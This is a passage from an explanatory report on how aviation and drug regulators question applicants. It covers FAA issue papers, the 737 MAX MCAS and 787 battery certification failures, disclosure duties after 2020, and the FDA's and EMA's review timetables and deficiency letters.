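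Since January 2023, Order 8100.20, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Issue Resolution and Appeal Processes* (2023), has provided another way to challenge a conclusion. An appeal can argue that a documented decision was wrong or inconsistent with the law or FAA guidance, even without new facts. Applicants can appeal, and so can FAA employees who were directly involved. An FAA engineer who thinks the agency conceded too much therefore now has a formal way to object.

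Three technical experts who had no part in the decision review the appeal. They must report in writing on any precedents, how safe the alternatives are, and whether the decision-makers explicitly considered anything besides safety and compliance, such as cost or delivery dates. This last check is weaker because it covers only explicit consideration, and few officials would write down that they had approved something to meet a delivery date. The FAA's head of aviation safety then decides, and the time limits from appeal to decision add up to 46 working days, or about nine weeks. The losing side can ask the FAA Administrator for a final review, but the Administrator may decline, and no court can review the result.

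The 2023 order also deals with issue papers that stall. If the project misses an agreed milestone, such as one for an issue paper, the project manager must report it to the certification office's manager. That manager and the applicant then agree on a time limit or refer the problem to senior managers, who can bring in independent experts. This makes it harder for either side to leave a difficult question unresolved, but it could also increase the pressure to settle the question before the engineers are satisfied.

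### The Order in late 2026 and its European counterpart

The 2014 version of Order 8110.112A is still in force. The FAA's *Orders & Notices*, which has entries up to 1 December 2026, lists it as active and without the change number that the titles of amended orders often include. When the FAA introduced the 2023 appeal process, it planned to add the rules on missed milestones to the next revision of either this Order or its general order on type certification. This Order has not had that revision, so staff have to read it alongside the 2023 appeal process. The FAA also reissued its guide to the reorganised offices on 4 October 2026. Abbott Aerospace's library lists a memorandum on deviating from the Order, *FAA-AIR-100-15-110-DM29* (2016), so practice may differ in places from the 2014 text.

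The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses Certification Review Items, which the FAA treats as equivalent to its own issue papers. When a European manufacturer seeks American approval, the FAA can adopt a Certification Review Item by attaching a short cover paper, which must state that the European position is equivalent to the one the FAA would have taken. The FAA still has to write its own paper for equivalent-safety findings and the certification basis. Adopting the European document spares the company from answering the same question twice, but it also means that the FAA doesn't question the company afresh.

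### What the format prevents and what it misses

An issue paper is hard to evade mainly because it is so narrow. In a long safety report, an applicant can answer nine questions well and avoid the tenth unnoticed. The omission would be obvious in a paper limited to whether a titanium mount can carry its loads in a fire. The applicant's own words also appear next to the FAA's position, so even a reader who knows little about aircraft can see when the applicant has responded to a request for a test by citing service history.

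The FAA relaxes this one-question rule when it reuses old work. For a new aircraft from the same applicant, staff can write a single "collector" paper that approves a list of earlier papers. Each earlier paper must be clearly worded, address an issue that is still current, and be generic enough to suit the new aircraft. The last condition is worrying because issue papers are useful largely for being specific. A requirement about one engine mount may seem to fit the next aircraft even though a change elsewhere has made the fire hotter. The FAA, the applicant and any foreign regulator can each object to including a paper on the list, so the protection depends on one of them checking that the paper still fits.

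Responsibility for the decision is fairly clear, although the signature line gives the title of an office rather than the official's name. The paper names the originator, project manager and project officer as contacts. The other staff who reviewed it initial a separate sheet, which the FAA does not send to the applicant. Someone inside the FAA can therefore work out who agreed to what, but an outsider might not be able to.

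Outsiders see little while the question is open. The FAA treats unfinished papers as internal deliberation and withholds them as far as freedom-of-information law allows. It may release closed papers after consulting the applicant and removing sensitive and proprietary information. Secrecy may let engineers write more frankly, and it protects any trade secrets in the papers. But it also prevents independent experts from pointing out a weak test while the FAA could still easily change it, unless the FAA has published a proposed special condition. Published memoranda on equivalent safety help later reviewers, but they explain a finding only after the FAA has made it.

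The most serious weakness is that the safeguards in the process, from the verbatim reply to the signature, apply only after someone has noticed the issue and a paper exists. The FAA acknowledges that staff often discover the need for a paper late, when significant features of the design become apparent. The applicant will usually see a problem first, but it has a reason not to raise it, because an issue paper may bring extra tests and delay. Under the 2014 procedure, the FAA only encourages applicants to raise problems.

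Congress went further in 2020, after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and told the FAA to require applicants for new and amended type certificates to disclose safety-critical information. An FAA notice, whose current version is dated 24 March 2026, explains how makers of transport airplanes should do this. An applicant that knowingly withholds such information now breaches a legal duty. The duty helps less when the company's own engineers have not recognised that a feature is critical to safety, because then neither the company nor the FAA knows to ask about it.

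## What went wrong in questioning Boeing, and what changed?

FAA staff and Boeing worked through 88 issue papers on the 737 MAX. None dealt with MCAS, the flight-control software that helped bring down a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA did see a new hazard in the 787's batteries and wrote special conditions for it, but then accepted an assumption that turned out to be false.

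Most of what is known about the MAX comes from two inquiries. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, focuses on the certification documents. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is harsher in tone but draws on internal Boeing emails.

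### What MCAS did and how it grew

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. As a result, in steep, fast turns the pilot's control column lost some of the smooth resistance that the regulations require. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It acted without pilot input when a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

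At first MCAS worked only at high speed, in conditions rare on airline flights, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing's test pilots then found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

The higher limit made the pilots' reaction time matter more. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. At that speed, a false activation would reach the old limit in about two seconds and the new one in about nine. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds, by which time the stabiliser would have moved about 1.1 degrees. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The reviewers found no studies to support it, and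 a NASA study of working airline pilots had found much slower reactions.

Boeing had its own contrary evidence. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". According to the House Committee, Boeing repeated this finding in internal documents from 2015 to 2018 but never gave it to the FAA, whose rules did not require Boeing to do so.

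MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing concluded that several false activations were no worse than one, because the crew would bring the aircraft back into balance each time. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times.

### Which documents reached the FAA

Boeing's safety assessment covered the software requirements only up to Revision C, which contained the high-speed version of MCAS. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so it saw no need to update the assessment. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C. Boeing also left the expansion to low speed out of its certification plans and its preliminary safety assessment.

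The FAA received a summary of the hazard analysis, but the assumptions behind it stayed in Boeing's internal coordination sheets. The summary arrived only when the FAA was about to authorise its official test flights, too late to influence the design. Boeing also kept its analysis of combined failures internal, although the European regulator had recommended including it in the certification evidence.

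A second question might have uncovered a problem with one calculation in Boeing's safety assessment. Boeing classed a certain MCAS failure as "hazardous", so its probability had to be no more than one in ten million. To meet that limit, Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by a one-in-a-thousand probability that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range. With this multiplier, a failure probability of one in 10,000 would meet a target that it would otherwise miss by a factor of a thousand. The reviewers said that the multiplier came from guidance for choosing flight tests and was not a standard way to show compliance with the safety rule. A regulator could have asked where the one in a thousand came from, and whether it still held after MCAS began to work at low speeds.

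Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. It told the House Committee that its staff had repeatedly mentioned MCAS to regulators and described it as new, and that they had reported its extension to low speeds. It also said that FAA personnel had watched the expanded system in flight tests. This is compatible with the reviewers' account, in which the FAA knew something about MCAS but received the information in fragments, through groups that did not talk to each other. Nobody at the FAA had a document that showed the single sensor, the new limit and the assumed reaction time together.

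### Why nobody at the FAA asked

Boeing's choice of words made MCAS look routine. The minutes of an internal meeting in June 2013 include a warning that emphasising MCAS as a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact". The staff agreed to keep calling it MCAS internally but to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the existing Speed Trim system. An authorised representative, a Boeing employee who makes certification decisions on the FAA's behalf, agreed to the plan.

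The House Committee accepts that the description was technically correct, but it was still misleading because MCAS had never flown on a commercial aircraft. A military tanker had an earlier version, but that version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the controls. If the FAA had asked for a list of differences between the two versions, it would have found most of the differences that later mattered.

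People inside Boeing asked good questions. In December 2015 an authorised representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 an adviser to the representatives asked what would happen if the sensor data were faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. The next day an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety or certification issue. The colleague who answered did not think it was a safety issue, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could end up badly out of balance. The House Committee found no sign that anyone passed these concerns to the FAA. Boeing employees could close these questions without producing evidence for the answers, whereas an FAA issue paper would have required it.

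Delegation to the manufacturer made such gaps more likely. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to Boeing's authorised organisation. It had originally kept responsibility for the two safety analyses most relevant to MCAS. It accepted one in December 2016 and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, but in the same step it let Boeing approve the corrected version, so Boeing judged its own answer to the FAA's objections.

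The Joint Authorities Technical Review objects to delegation by an office that lacks the staff to supervise it, not to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities use. Boeing's authorised organisation had about 1,500 people. The FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers, some of whom may have been new to the work. Boeing's procedures also required its representatives to try to settle difficulties internally before going to the FAA. In a 2016 company survey that the House Committee obtained, 39% of the representatives who replied said they perceived undue pressure.

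The rules for modified aircraft narrowed the review further. Because the MAX was a new version of an old design, the FAA looked only at what had changed and what the changes affected. The angle-of-attack sensors had not changed, and MCAS did not affect them, so the review excluded them even though they now controlled MCAS. The reviewers recommended also examining the parts that affect a change.

### Would an issue paper have helped?

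According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, FAA specialists would probably have required an issue paper if they had understood MCAS, because Boeing was using the stabiliser in a way the regulations had not foreseen. The paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise the nose. This is expert judgement made after two crashes, when the danger was obvious, but the question of whether the stabiliser could do this follows directly from what MCAS did.

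The MAX's rudder cables show that raising a concern in an issue paper is not always enough. In a 1997 issue paper on the previous 737, the FAA warned Boeing that new engines would reopen the question of whether fragments from a broken engine could cut the controls. When the MAX arrived with new engines, FAA managers offered Boeing a way to show compliance without changing the design. At least six specialists refused to agree to the issue paper on this method. In January 2017 an expert panel concluded that the method did not meet the regulation's minimum level of safety. The responsible manager replied that the FAA had followed all its rules and procedures, and the cable design did not change. The House Committee counted at least 18 FAA officials who had recommended otherwise.

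Neither crash involved the rudder cables, so the crashes do not prove the specialists right. But the panel had questioned whether the aircraft was safe enough, and the manager replied about procedure. The same reply from an applicant to the FAA would have been evasive.

### The 787 battery and the answer the FAA accepted

The 787 gave the FAA a chance to question a new technology from the start. The agency's special conditions for the plane's lithium-ion batteries required a design that prevented any self-sustaining, uncontrolled rise in temperature or pressure. On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. Nine days later, another 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after a battery failed, and the FAA grounded the US fleet of 787s.

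In 2014, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, reported on the Boston fire. It found that a short circuit inside one cell had overheated that cell and then its neighbours. Boeing had assumed that such a short circuit would release smoke from one cell without spreading to others, relying partly on an early test in which engineers drove a nail into a cell. It had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight hours, but the fleet had two serious battery failures in fewer than 100,000.

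The NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to design for the worst effects of a short circuit, and the FAA for failing to notice. In a second round of questions, the FAA could have asked why a nail was a fair substitute for a manufacturing defect, and what would happen if the neighbouring cells did overheat. According to the House Committee's summary of the report, the NTSB also found that manufacturers had too little guidance on justifying key assumptions, and FAA engineers had too little on checking compliance.

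Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, told the committee that a colleague had proposed a steel container for the batteries during certification. He said FAA managers did not support the proposal and left the decision to Boeing's authorised organisation, which decided the batteries needed no enclosure. After the fires, the FAA required a steel container vented to the outside. This is one witness's account, but if it is correct, the FAA had identified the right question and a good answer to it before the aircraft entered service.

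### The duty to disclose

After the crashes, the FAA kept the MAX grounded while it questioned Boeing again. In December 2019, Boeing's Elizabeth Pasztor sent the FAA Revision V of the flight-control system description and asked for a reply within 20 days (*Re-Submittal of Deliverable 2, Certification Plan 23168*, 2019). The FAA also set up an independent board of safety, systems and flight-test experts to evaluate the new MCAS (*737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022). The first three safety issues in the FAA's summary of its review are MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the extent of its control over the stabiliser. Boeing employees had raised the first two in 2015 and 2016. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, activates once per event, and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back on the column.

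Congress tried to make sure that the FAA would hear about the next MCAS earlier. Section 105 of the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 applies to makers of large passenger and cargo aircraft, even where the FAA has delegated the work. They must give the FAA:

- the design, purpose and failure modes of any system that can change the flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew;
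- the same details for the autopilot and automatic throttle;
- any failure or operating condition that the company expects to have hazardous or catastrophic results;
- any poor handling quality that meets the rules only because software corrects it;
- the safety assessments for these systems and for any others whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

MCAS would have fallen under the first and fourth items whatever Boeing called it, and the 2012 simulator result would probably have fallen under the third. Companies must also report any discovery or design change that would materially alter what they have already submitted, which would have covered the 2016 redesign. The FAA must check at several milestones whether a system has changed enough to count as novel. A company that knowingly breaks the rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for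 Boeing, so the FAA's power to withhold a certificate is probably the stronger incentive.

FAA Notice 8110.118 (2023) turned the duty into instructions for applicants and staff. Even under these rules, Boeing would have left repeated MCAS activations off a list of dangerous failures, because it considered them no worse than a single activation. But the FAA would at least have had the description of MCAS, which it could have used to question that view.

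The same law restricts delegation. For a feature whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, the FAA must now review and validate the assumptions about human behaviour before it lets the manufacturer make the safety findings. Manufacturers may not stop their authorised representatives from talking to FAA staff. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had recommended similar changes. It had also advised the FAA to refuse any description of a function that was scattered over several documents, and to demand substantive support for every assumption.

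### The letters on the 777X and the MAX 7

The FAA soon showed that it had changed. When Boeing wanted to begin official certification flights with the 777X, a new version of its large 777, the FAA's Boeing office refused in a letter of 13 May 2021. The office said that the technical data were not mature enough and that the preliminary safety assessment was not ready for review. It also raised concerns about a central avionics system and about a test flight in December 2020, when the aircraft's nose pitched without a command from the pilots. The FAA wanted Boeing to carry out all the corrective actions from its investigation of that event and to explain why software deliveries were repeatedly delayed.

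On the MAX, the FAA received the hazard analysis when official test flights were about to start. On the 777X, the FAA would not allow official test flights to start without a safety assessment it could review. It gave permission in July 2024, more than three years after the letter.

The letters on the MAX 7, the smallest version of the MAX, concerned the safety assessments. In September 2022 the FAA told Boeing that it had accepted only about a tenth of them and asked for a realistic schedule for the rest. In October it wrote that it could not finish reviewing some submissions because information about human-factors assumptions in catastrophic situations was missing or incomplete. An assumption about how pilots would behave had been central to the MCAS failure. This time the FAA sent the documents back and told Boeing to check that all the remaining assessments followed FAA guidance.

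Boeing was then facing a deadline in the 2020 law. From late December 2022, the FAA could not certify a large aircraft without a modern crew-alerting system, which the MAX lacked. Congress lifted the deadline for the MAX 7 and the larger MAX 10 in exchange for safety improvements to the whole MAX fleet. Boeing later asked for a temporary exemption for the MAX 7 because its engine anti-ice system could overheat and damage the engine's air inlet. It withdrew the request in January 2024 and began redesigning the system. At the end of 2025, neither the MAX 7 nor the 777X had been certified. Boeing then expected the MAX 7 to be certified in 2026 and the first 777X to be delivered in 2027, seven years later than first planned.

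### Slower approvals and better arguments

Manufacturers complain that the FAA now takes too long, re-examines work it used to delegate, and clarifies its expectations only after engineers have finished. Kelly Ortberg, Boeing's chief executive, told investors in September 2025 that the 777X was performing well but certification was behind plan. Delays can also reduce safety, because airlines keep flying older aircraft while they wait.

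Some of this is fair. The Joint Authorities Technical Review heard FAA officials complain that their guidance was vague, and it found only two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme. An office that small probably has to either read everything slowly or carelessly skip some of it. The reviewers wanted more engineers and simpler procedures, which would help with both the delays and the carelessness.

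The usual reply is that the applicant causes much of the delay. The FAA could not review information that Boeing had left out of its MAX 7 submissions. The 777X also had mechanical problems that no regulator's letter caused, including cracked engine-mounting parts that stopped test flights in August 2024.

Schedule pressure can also weaken the FAA's questioning. In late 2018 Boeing decided to stop putting lightning-protective copper foil on part of the 787's wings. According to the House Committee, Boeing had built about 40 sets of wings without the foil before the FAA agreed. The FAA's Boeing office rejected the change on 22 February 2019, Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later. One FAA official told the committee's staff that building the wings first had let Boeing argue that it was too late to change them. Formally, the approval requirement still held, since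 Boeing delivered none of the aircraft before the FAA approved the change.

The length of a review is therefore weak evidence of its quality. The three years between the 777X letter and the first official test flights show that the FAA was willing to wait, but not how much of that time went into correcting the safety argument rather than into software, engines or queues at the FAA. The best evidence of improvement is the redesign of MCAS, where the faults and the corrections are both public, but it followed two crashes and a worldwide grounding. For the MAX 7, a fair test would count the assumptions that Boeing newly tested, changed or abandoned between the assessments the FAA returned in 2022 and the versions it later accepted, but neither Boeing nor the FAA publishes those documents.

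## How do drug regulators question applicants before deciding?

Drug regulators question companies on a timetable, so a company applying to sell a new medicine knows roughly when each round of questions will come and how long it will have to answer. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the company may sell the medicine. In the European Union, most new medicines go to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose scientific committee advises the European Commission to approve or refuse them. Both systems aim to finish a first review in about a year.

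Suppose a company has developed a pill for high blood pressure and tested it on 1,200 patients in its trials. Fourteen of them had raised levels of liver enzymes in their blood, a possible sign of liver damage, and nine of the 14 then left the trial. The company did not report what happened to those nine afterwards.

### The pill at the FDA

Before its main trial begins, the company can ask the FDA for a special protocol assessment. It sends the trial design with specific questions, such as whether the chosen measure of benefit would support the claim it hopes to make. The FDA replies in writing within 45 days and explains any disagreement. Like an issue paper, this lets the two sides settle what would count as proof before anyone knows the results.

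The review timetable comes from the FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, which lists commitments the agency negotiated with the industry, whose fees help pay for reviews. The FDA aims to meet its decision dates for 90% of applications. If it misses one, the drug stays unapproved. Priority review is for drugs that would greatly improve the treatment of a serious condition. The times below run from the day the FDA receives the application, except in the last row.

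| Step | Standard review | Priority review | Effect on the application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing decision | Day 60 | Day 60 | The FDA can refuse to review it |
| Day 74 letter | Day 74 | Day 74 | Early notice of problems |
| Information request | Any time | Any time | The FDA may decide without the answer |
| Discipline review letter | When one team finishes | When one team finishes | Provisional list of deficiencies |
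| Mid-cycle call | About halfway | About halfway | Progress report |
| Late-cycle meeting | About month 9 | About month 6 | Last full discussion before the decision |
| Decision | Month 12 | Month 8 | Approval or a complete response letter |
| Decision on a resubmission | 2 or 6 months later | 2 or 6 months later | Approval or another letter |

Before applying, the company meets with the FDA to agree on what a complete application must contain. The company may submit a few minor items up to 30 days after applying, but it must include the full report of the main trial in the original application. If the application is incomplete, the FDA refuses to file it, which means the full review does not start.

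The company can insist on a review anyway, which is called filing over protest, but the FDA then skips most of the questioning. It holds no mid-cycle call or late-cycle meeting, and generally doesn't send information requests or review amendments. It also sets no deadline for reviewing a later resubmission. Few companies would want this, because the questions are their chance to fix the application before the decision.

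The application for the blood pressure pill is complete, so the FDA files it. Its Day 74 letter to the company describes any problems that staff noticed while deciding whether to file, and gives the planned review dates. Even if the letter doesn't mention the liver, reviewers may still raise concerns about it later, because the detailed review has barely begun.

The FDA sends an information request when it needs something specific, such as the later test results of the nine patients. The company faces no fine for ignoring it, but the FDA does not pause its review period while it waits. A single team, such as the toxicologists, sends a discipline review letter once it has finished its part of the review. The letter is provisional because the officials who will decide may not yet agree with it.

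At the mid-cycle call, FDA staff tell the company about any significant issues and major safety concerns they have found so far. The late-cycle meeting is more formal, and the official who will sign the decision is expected to attend. At least ten days before the meeting, or two days in an expedited review, the FDA sends the company a short memorandum on the substantive problems. The FDA aims to finish its main reviews before sending it, so the memorandum gives the company its best view of the FDA's objections while it can still reply. At the meeting, the two sides discuss these problems, what further data the company might send, and whether the FDA will consider those data in the current review or the next.

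If a company submits a major new study report or reanalysis during a review, the FDA can extend its deadline by three months. It normally does so only if the new material could lead to approval in the current review cycle. Each review can be extended only once, so a company cannot keep it open by sending evidence in instalments.

If the FDA completes its review and will not approve the application in its present form, it sends a complete response letter. Each letter describes the specific deficiencies and may recommend ways to fix them, according to the FDA's *Complete Response Letters*, a database where the agency now publishes redacted copies. The company can then resubmit, withdraw the application or ask for a hearing. If the company does nothing for a year, the FDA may treat the application as withdrawn.

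### Two classes of resubmission

A resubmission must address every deficiency in the letter. If the company addresses only nine out of ten, its response does not meet the FDA's definition of a resubmission, and the review deadline does not apply.

A Class 1 resubmission contains only small items, such as revised labels, updated data on how long the drug keeps, a minor reanalysis of old data, or a promise to carry out studies after approval. The FDA aims to decide on it within two months. A resubmission that contains anything else is Class 2, and the FDA aims to decide on it within six months. A routine safety update belongs in Class 1 unless it contains a large amount of new information, including important side effects the company had not reported before.

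For the pill, a slightly different analysis of the existing liver data would probably be Class 1, and a new trial would certainly be Class 2. A company in a hurry has a reason to present a substantial answer as a minor clarification, so it matters that the FDA decides which answers are minor.

A company that disputes a decision can appeal to successively higher officials, and the FDA aims to answer each appeal within 30 days. An official who rejects an appeal should explain why and describe what the company could do to change the FDA's decision.

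### The same pill in Europe

At EMA, the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use puts two of its members, the rapporteur and co-rapporteur, in charge of the application. According to EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step*, their teams assess the evidence independently, which gives EMA two chances to notice the missing liver results. Other members check whether the reasoning is sound, and the committee adopts a single list of questions by day 120. Until then, EMA expects the company not to contact the rapporteurs.

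The EMA then stops the clock while the company prepares its answers. The EMA's *Time allowed for applicants to respond to questions and issues* (2009) gives the company three months, and up to three more if it can justify them scientifically. During the pause, the company can ask the rapporteurs what a question means and whether its planned answer seems adequate. Like any detailed feedback, these conversations help both honest companies and companies that only want to find out what the committee will accept.

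EMA also says companies should not use their answers to introduce substantial data from new studies unless the committee asked for them. Otherwise a company could apply too early and finish its application during the review.

The clock restarts at day 121. By day 180 the committee has assessed the answers and usually adopts a second list, the list of outstanding issues. If the company replied to the first list by saying that raised liver enzymes are common and usually harmless, the committee can use the second list to point out that this doesn't address the nine patients and ask for their results again. The company now has one month to answer, or two in exceptional cases, and may add very little new study data.

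After the second pause, either side can request an oral explanation, in which the company answers the committee in person. The committee may also consult outside doctors, scientists and patients. It adopts its opinion by day 210, by majority vote if members cannot agree. EMA publishes any dissenting opinions with the names of the members who hold them.

A company that disagrees with the opinion has 15 days to request a re-examination. EMA appoints a new rapporteur and co-rapporteur, who consider only the points the company raises and the data the committee already had. The company therefore cannot use the re-examination to supply the liver results it left out.

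### Major objections and other concerns

The committee divides its questions into major objections and other concerns. It cannot recommend approving the medicine until the company resolves every major objection. The company must also address the other concerns, but these usually affect the conditions of approval or the information given to doctors and patients.

The committee would probably raise a major objection about the nine patients, because it cannot weigh the pill's benefits against its risks without knowing whether their liver damage was lasting. It would class an unclear instruction about what to do after a missed dose as an "other concern". If the company answered 99 of 100 questions but not the one about the liver, the pill would still not be ready for approval, although an unranked list would make the application look almost finished.

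The ranking of questions begins before the company has seen them. The EMA's *Day 80 critical assessment report* (2021) is a template for both the rapporteurs' draft at day 80 and the final list of questions at day 120, so the other committee members have time to dispute a ranking. The committee also uses the ranking later, as the EMA usually holds an oral explanation when major objections remain.

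### How companies stretched the clock stops

The 2009 rules normally allow four months of pauses in total, or eight if the committee grants both extensions. In practice, extensions became routine. The trade publication Pink Sheet reported in *EMA Tightens Clock-Stop Rules To Address Impact On Drug Approval Timelines* that in 2022 the average time spent in pauses exceeded the average time spent on assessment. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported in *EMA opens door to reliance on FDA GMP* that the average pause time reached 239 days in the second quarter of 2024, almost the full eight months.

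EMA responded without new rules. It introduced a standard form for extension requests in April 2024 (RAPS, 2024), and its committees began to apply the 2009 rules more strictly. An internal group now makes sure the committees discuss every request systematically. The average clock stop fell to 159 days in 2025, 46 days below the 2022 peak, according to the EMA's *Key achievements in 2025*.

The Pink Sheet's *EMA’s Tougher Stance On Substandard Filings Shows Early Success* reports that the companies EMA refused extra time still answered within the agreed time, and none withdrew its application. This suggests that some companies had been asking for time they did not need. But the findings are early, and punctual answers are not necessarily good ones. A better test would compare how many major objections remained after the second round in applications with and without an extension.

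EMA is also working to meet companies earlier, so that it receives fewer immature applications. In March 2025 it began a two-year pilot in which a single rapporteur handles the simpler applications for biosimilars, which are close copies of existing biological medicines. The pilot requires fewer scarce experts, but these applications no longer get a second independent reading.

The EU published a new medicines regulation and directive on 3 December 2026. They enter into force on 23 December, and most of their provisions apply from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) by EPTRI, a paediatric research organisation. The European Commission's health department, DG SANTE, describes the main changes in *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026). The standard assessment will shrink from 210 active days to 180, so EMA will have to move its second list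 of questions, which now comes at day 180. Companies will be able to submit data in phases for medicines of major public health interest.

In the separate procedure where national agencies share the work, regulators will be able to end the review of a poor or immature application within 90 days. This resembles the FDA's refusal to file, but reviewers get an extra month to find that the application is inadequate.

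### How to write a deficiency

A timetable is of little use if the questions are vague. If a reviewer writes, "Please provide more information about liver safety," the company could respond with its safety monitoring policy, a review of published research or a summary of the whole trial, without mentioning the nine patients.

The FDA's staff who review medical devices have detailed advice on avoiding this, the FDA's *Developing and Responding to Deficiencies in Accordance with the Least Burdensome Provisions* (2022). A good deficiency has four elements. The reviewer acknowledges what the company submitted, with page or section numbers where useful, and identifies what is missing or inadequate. The reviewer then explains how the problem affects the decision, citing a rule, guidance document or recognised standard if one applies. Finally, the reviewer asks explicitly for the information needed,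 and may suggest other ways to settle the issue. The question about the pill could become:

> Your trial report lists 14 patients with raised liver enzymes, nine of whom left the trial. It gives no liver test results for those nine after they left. Without these results, we cannot tell whether the drug caused lasting damage, so we cannot decide whether its benefits outweigh its risks. For each of the nine, please send every liver test result until the values returned to normal or you lost contact with the patient. If you cannot obtain a patient's results, describe how you tried, and repeat your risk analysis assuming the damage was permanent.

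The company can no longer answer by describing its monitoring policy, because anyone can check whether it has accounted for all nine patients. The last sentence gives the company an alternative if it cannot trace some patients, and makes missing data count against the drug.

The FDA also recommends that the company repeat the question word for word in its reply, then either supply the information, explain why the issue does not affect the decision, or offer different information and explain why it is enough. In later rounds, the company should repeat both the original question and the follow-up, so that a new reviewer can see whether the answers still address what the FDA first asked.

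One of the FDA's worked examples involves a device that punctures the skin. The company tested how fast the handpiece oscillates but did not test the puncture rate, as a regulation requires. The FDA asks for bench tests under the worst realistic conditions, with reasons for the test set-up and the pass mark. The company replies that it did not run the test because the device is a modified version of its own earlier model, and none of the changes affect the puncture rate.

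The FDA warns that its sample replies would not necessarily be good enough. This reply needs a second question about what the company changed and how it knows that the puncture rate stayed the same.

Before the FDA sends a deficiency letter, a supervisor checks that each item has the four elements and bears on the decision. The letter lists the most important items first. The FDA divides them into major deficiencies, which would prevent approval, minor ones, which the company must fix but can fix easily, and additional considerations, which need no reply. Reviewers try to settle minor points by phone or email so that the letter is mainly about the major ones.

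US law allows device reviewers to request only the minimum information necessary for the decision, although it does not lower the standard for approval. This limit prevents idle questions, but it also makes exploratory ones harder to justify. The format works best when the reviewer already knows what is missing. FAA staff could not have written such a question about MCAS, so regulators also need to ask for broader information, such as the disclosures that Congress now requires from aircraft makers.

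The FDA's drug reviewers use a similar approach, known as four-part harmony, in which they state what the company provided, what the problem is, what the FDA needs and why. *PDUFA VII negotiations wind up; CMC, IT modernization issues resolved* (Oakes, 2021) reported that the FDA and industry were adding these principles to their commitments on questions about product quality. The next set of commitments may go a little further. *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) reports a proposal that information requests sent after the late-cycle meeting describe the issue that prompted them. Companies need that context most at this stage because they have little time left to correct a misunderstanding.

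### Clocks, priorities and unanswered questions

The FDA's drug reviewers keep the clock running while the company answers, so a slow reply mostly hurts the company. EMA stops the clock, and the company can ask for longer pauses. The average clock stop shows how much a company can lengthen the review if the committee is lenient, though EMA's assessors lose no working days while they wait. The FDA's device reviewers also put an application on hold when they send a letter with major deficiencies, so the difference is not simply between American and European regulation.

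A deadline does not force either agency to approve a weak application. The FDA meets its target by issuing any complete decision, including a complete response letter, and EMA's committee can adopt a negative opinion at day 210. Reviewers may still feel pressure to approve a drug that patients are waiting for.

EMA marks priorities more clearly than the FDA during a drug review, because it ranks each question on its list from the start. The FDA's drug reviewers identify the significant problems at the mid-cycle call and in the late-cycle memorandum, but a company that receives an information request in the third month may not know whether approval depends on it. The ranks in the FDA's device letters are closer to EMA's system.

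If the pill's maker never explains what happened to the nine patients, the FDA can list the gap in a complete response letter, and the company must address it to get another review. The company can resubmit as many times as it is willing to pay for. The EMA repeats the question in its second list and can then recommend refusal, after which the company would need a new application. A company with one remaining chance has more reason to answer fully, but less opportunity to recover if it misunderstands a question.

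Both agencies can also approve a medicine and require further studies afterwards. For standard applications, the FDA aims to tell the company about these studies at least eight weeks before the decision, including their purpose and the patients they should cover. Some doubts can only be settled by such studies, because ruling out a rarer harm takes a much larger group of patients. Even if none of the 1,200 patients suffered liver failure, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 400, since with no cases the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is roughly three divided by the number of patients.

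The nine patients are a different matter, because the company could try to trace them now, while approval still depends on its answer.

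## Do deficiency letters lead to better drug applications?

About half of new drugs fail their first FDA review, and the FDA later approves nearly half of those (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval*, 2014). However, approval after a deficiency letter does not prove that the application improved, because the company may have changed very little or the FDA may have changed its mind.

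### What happened to 302 new drugs

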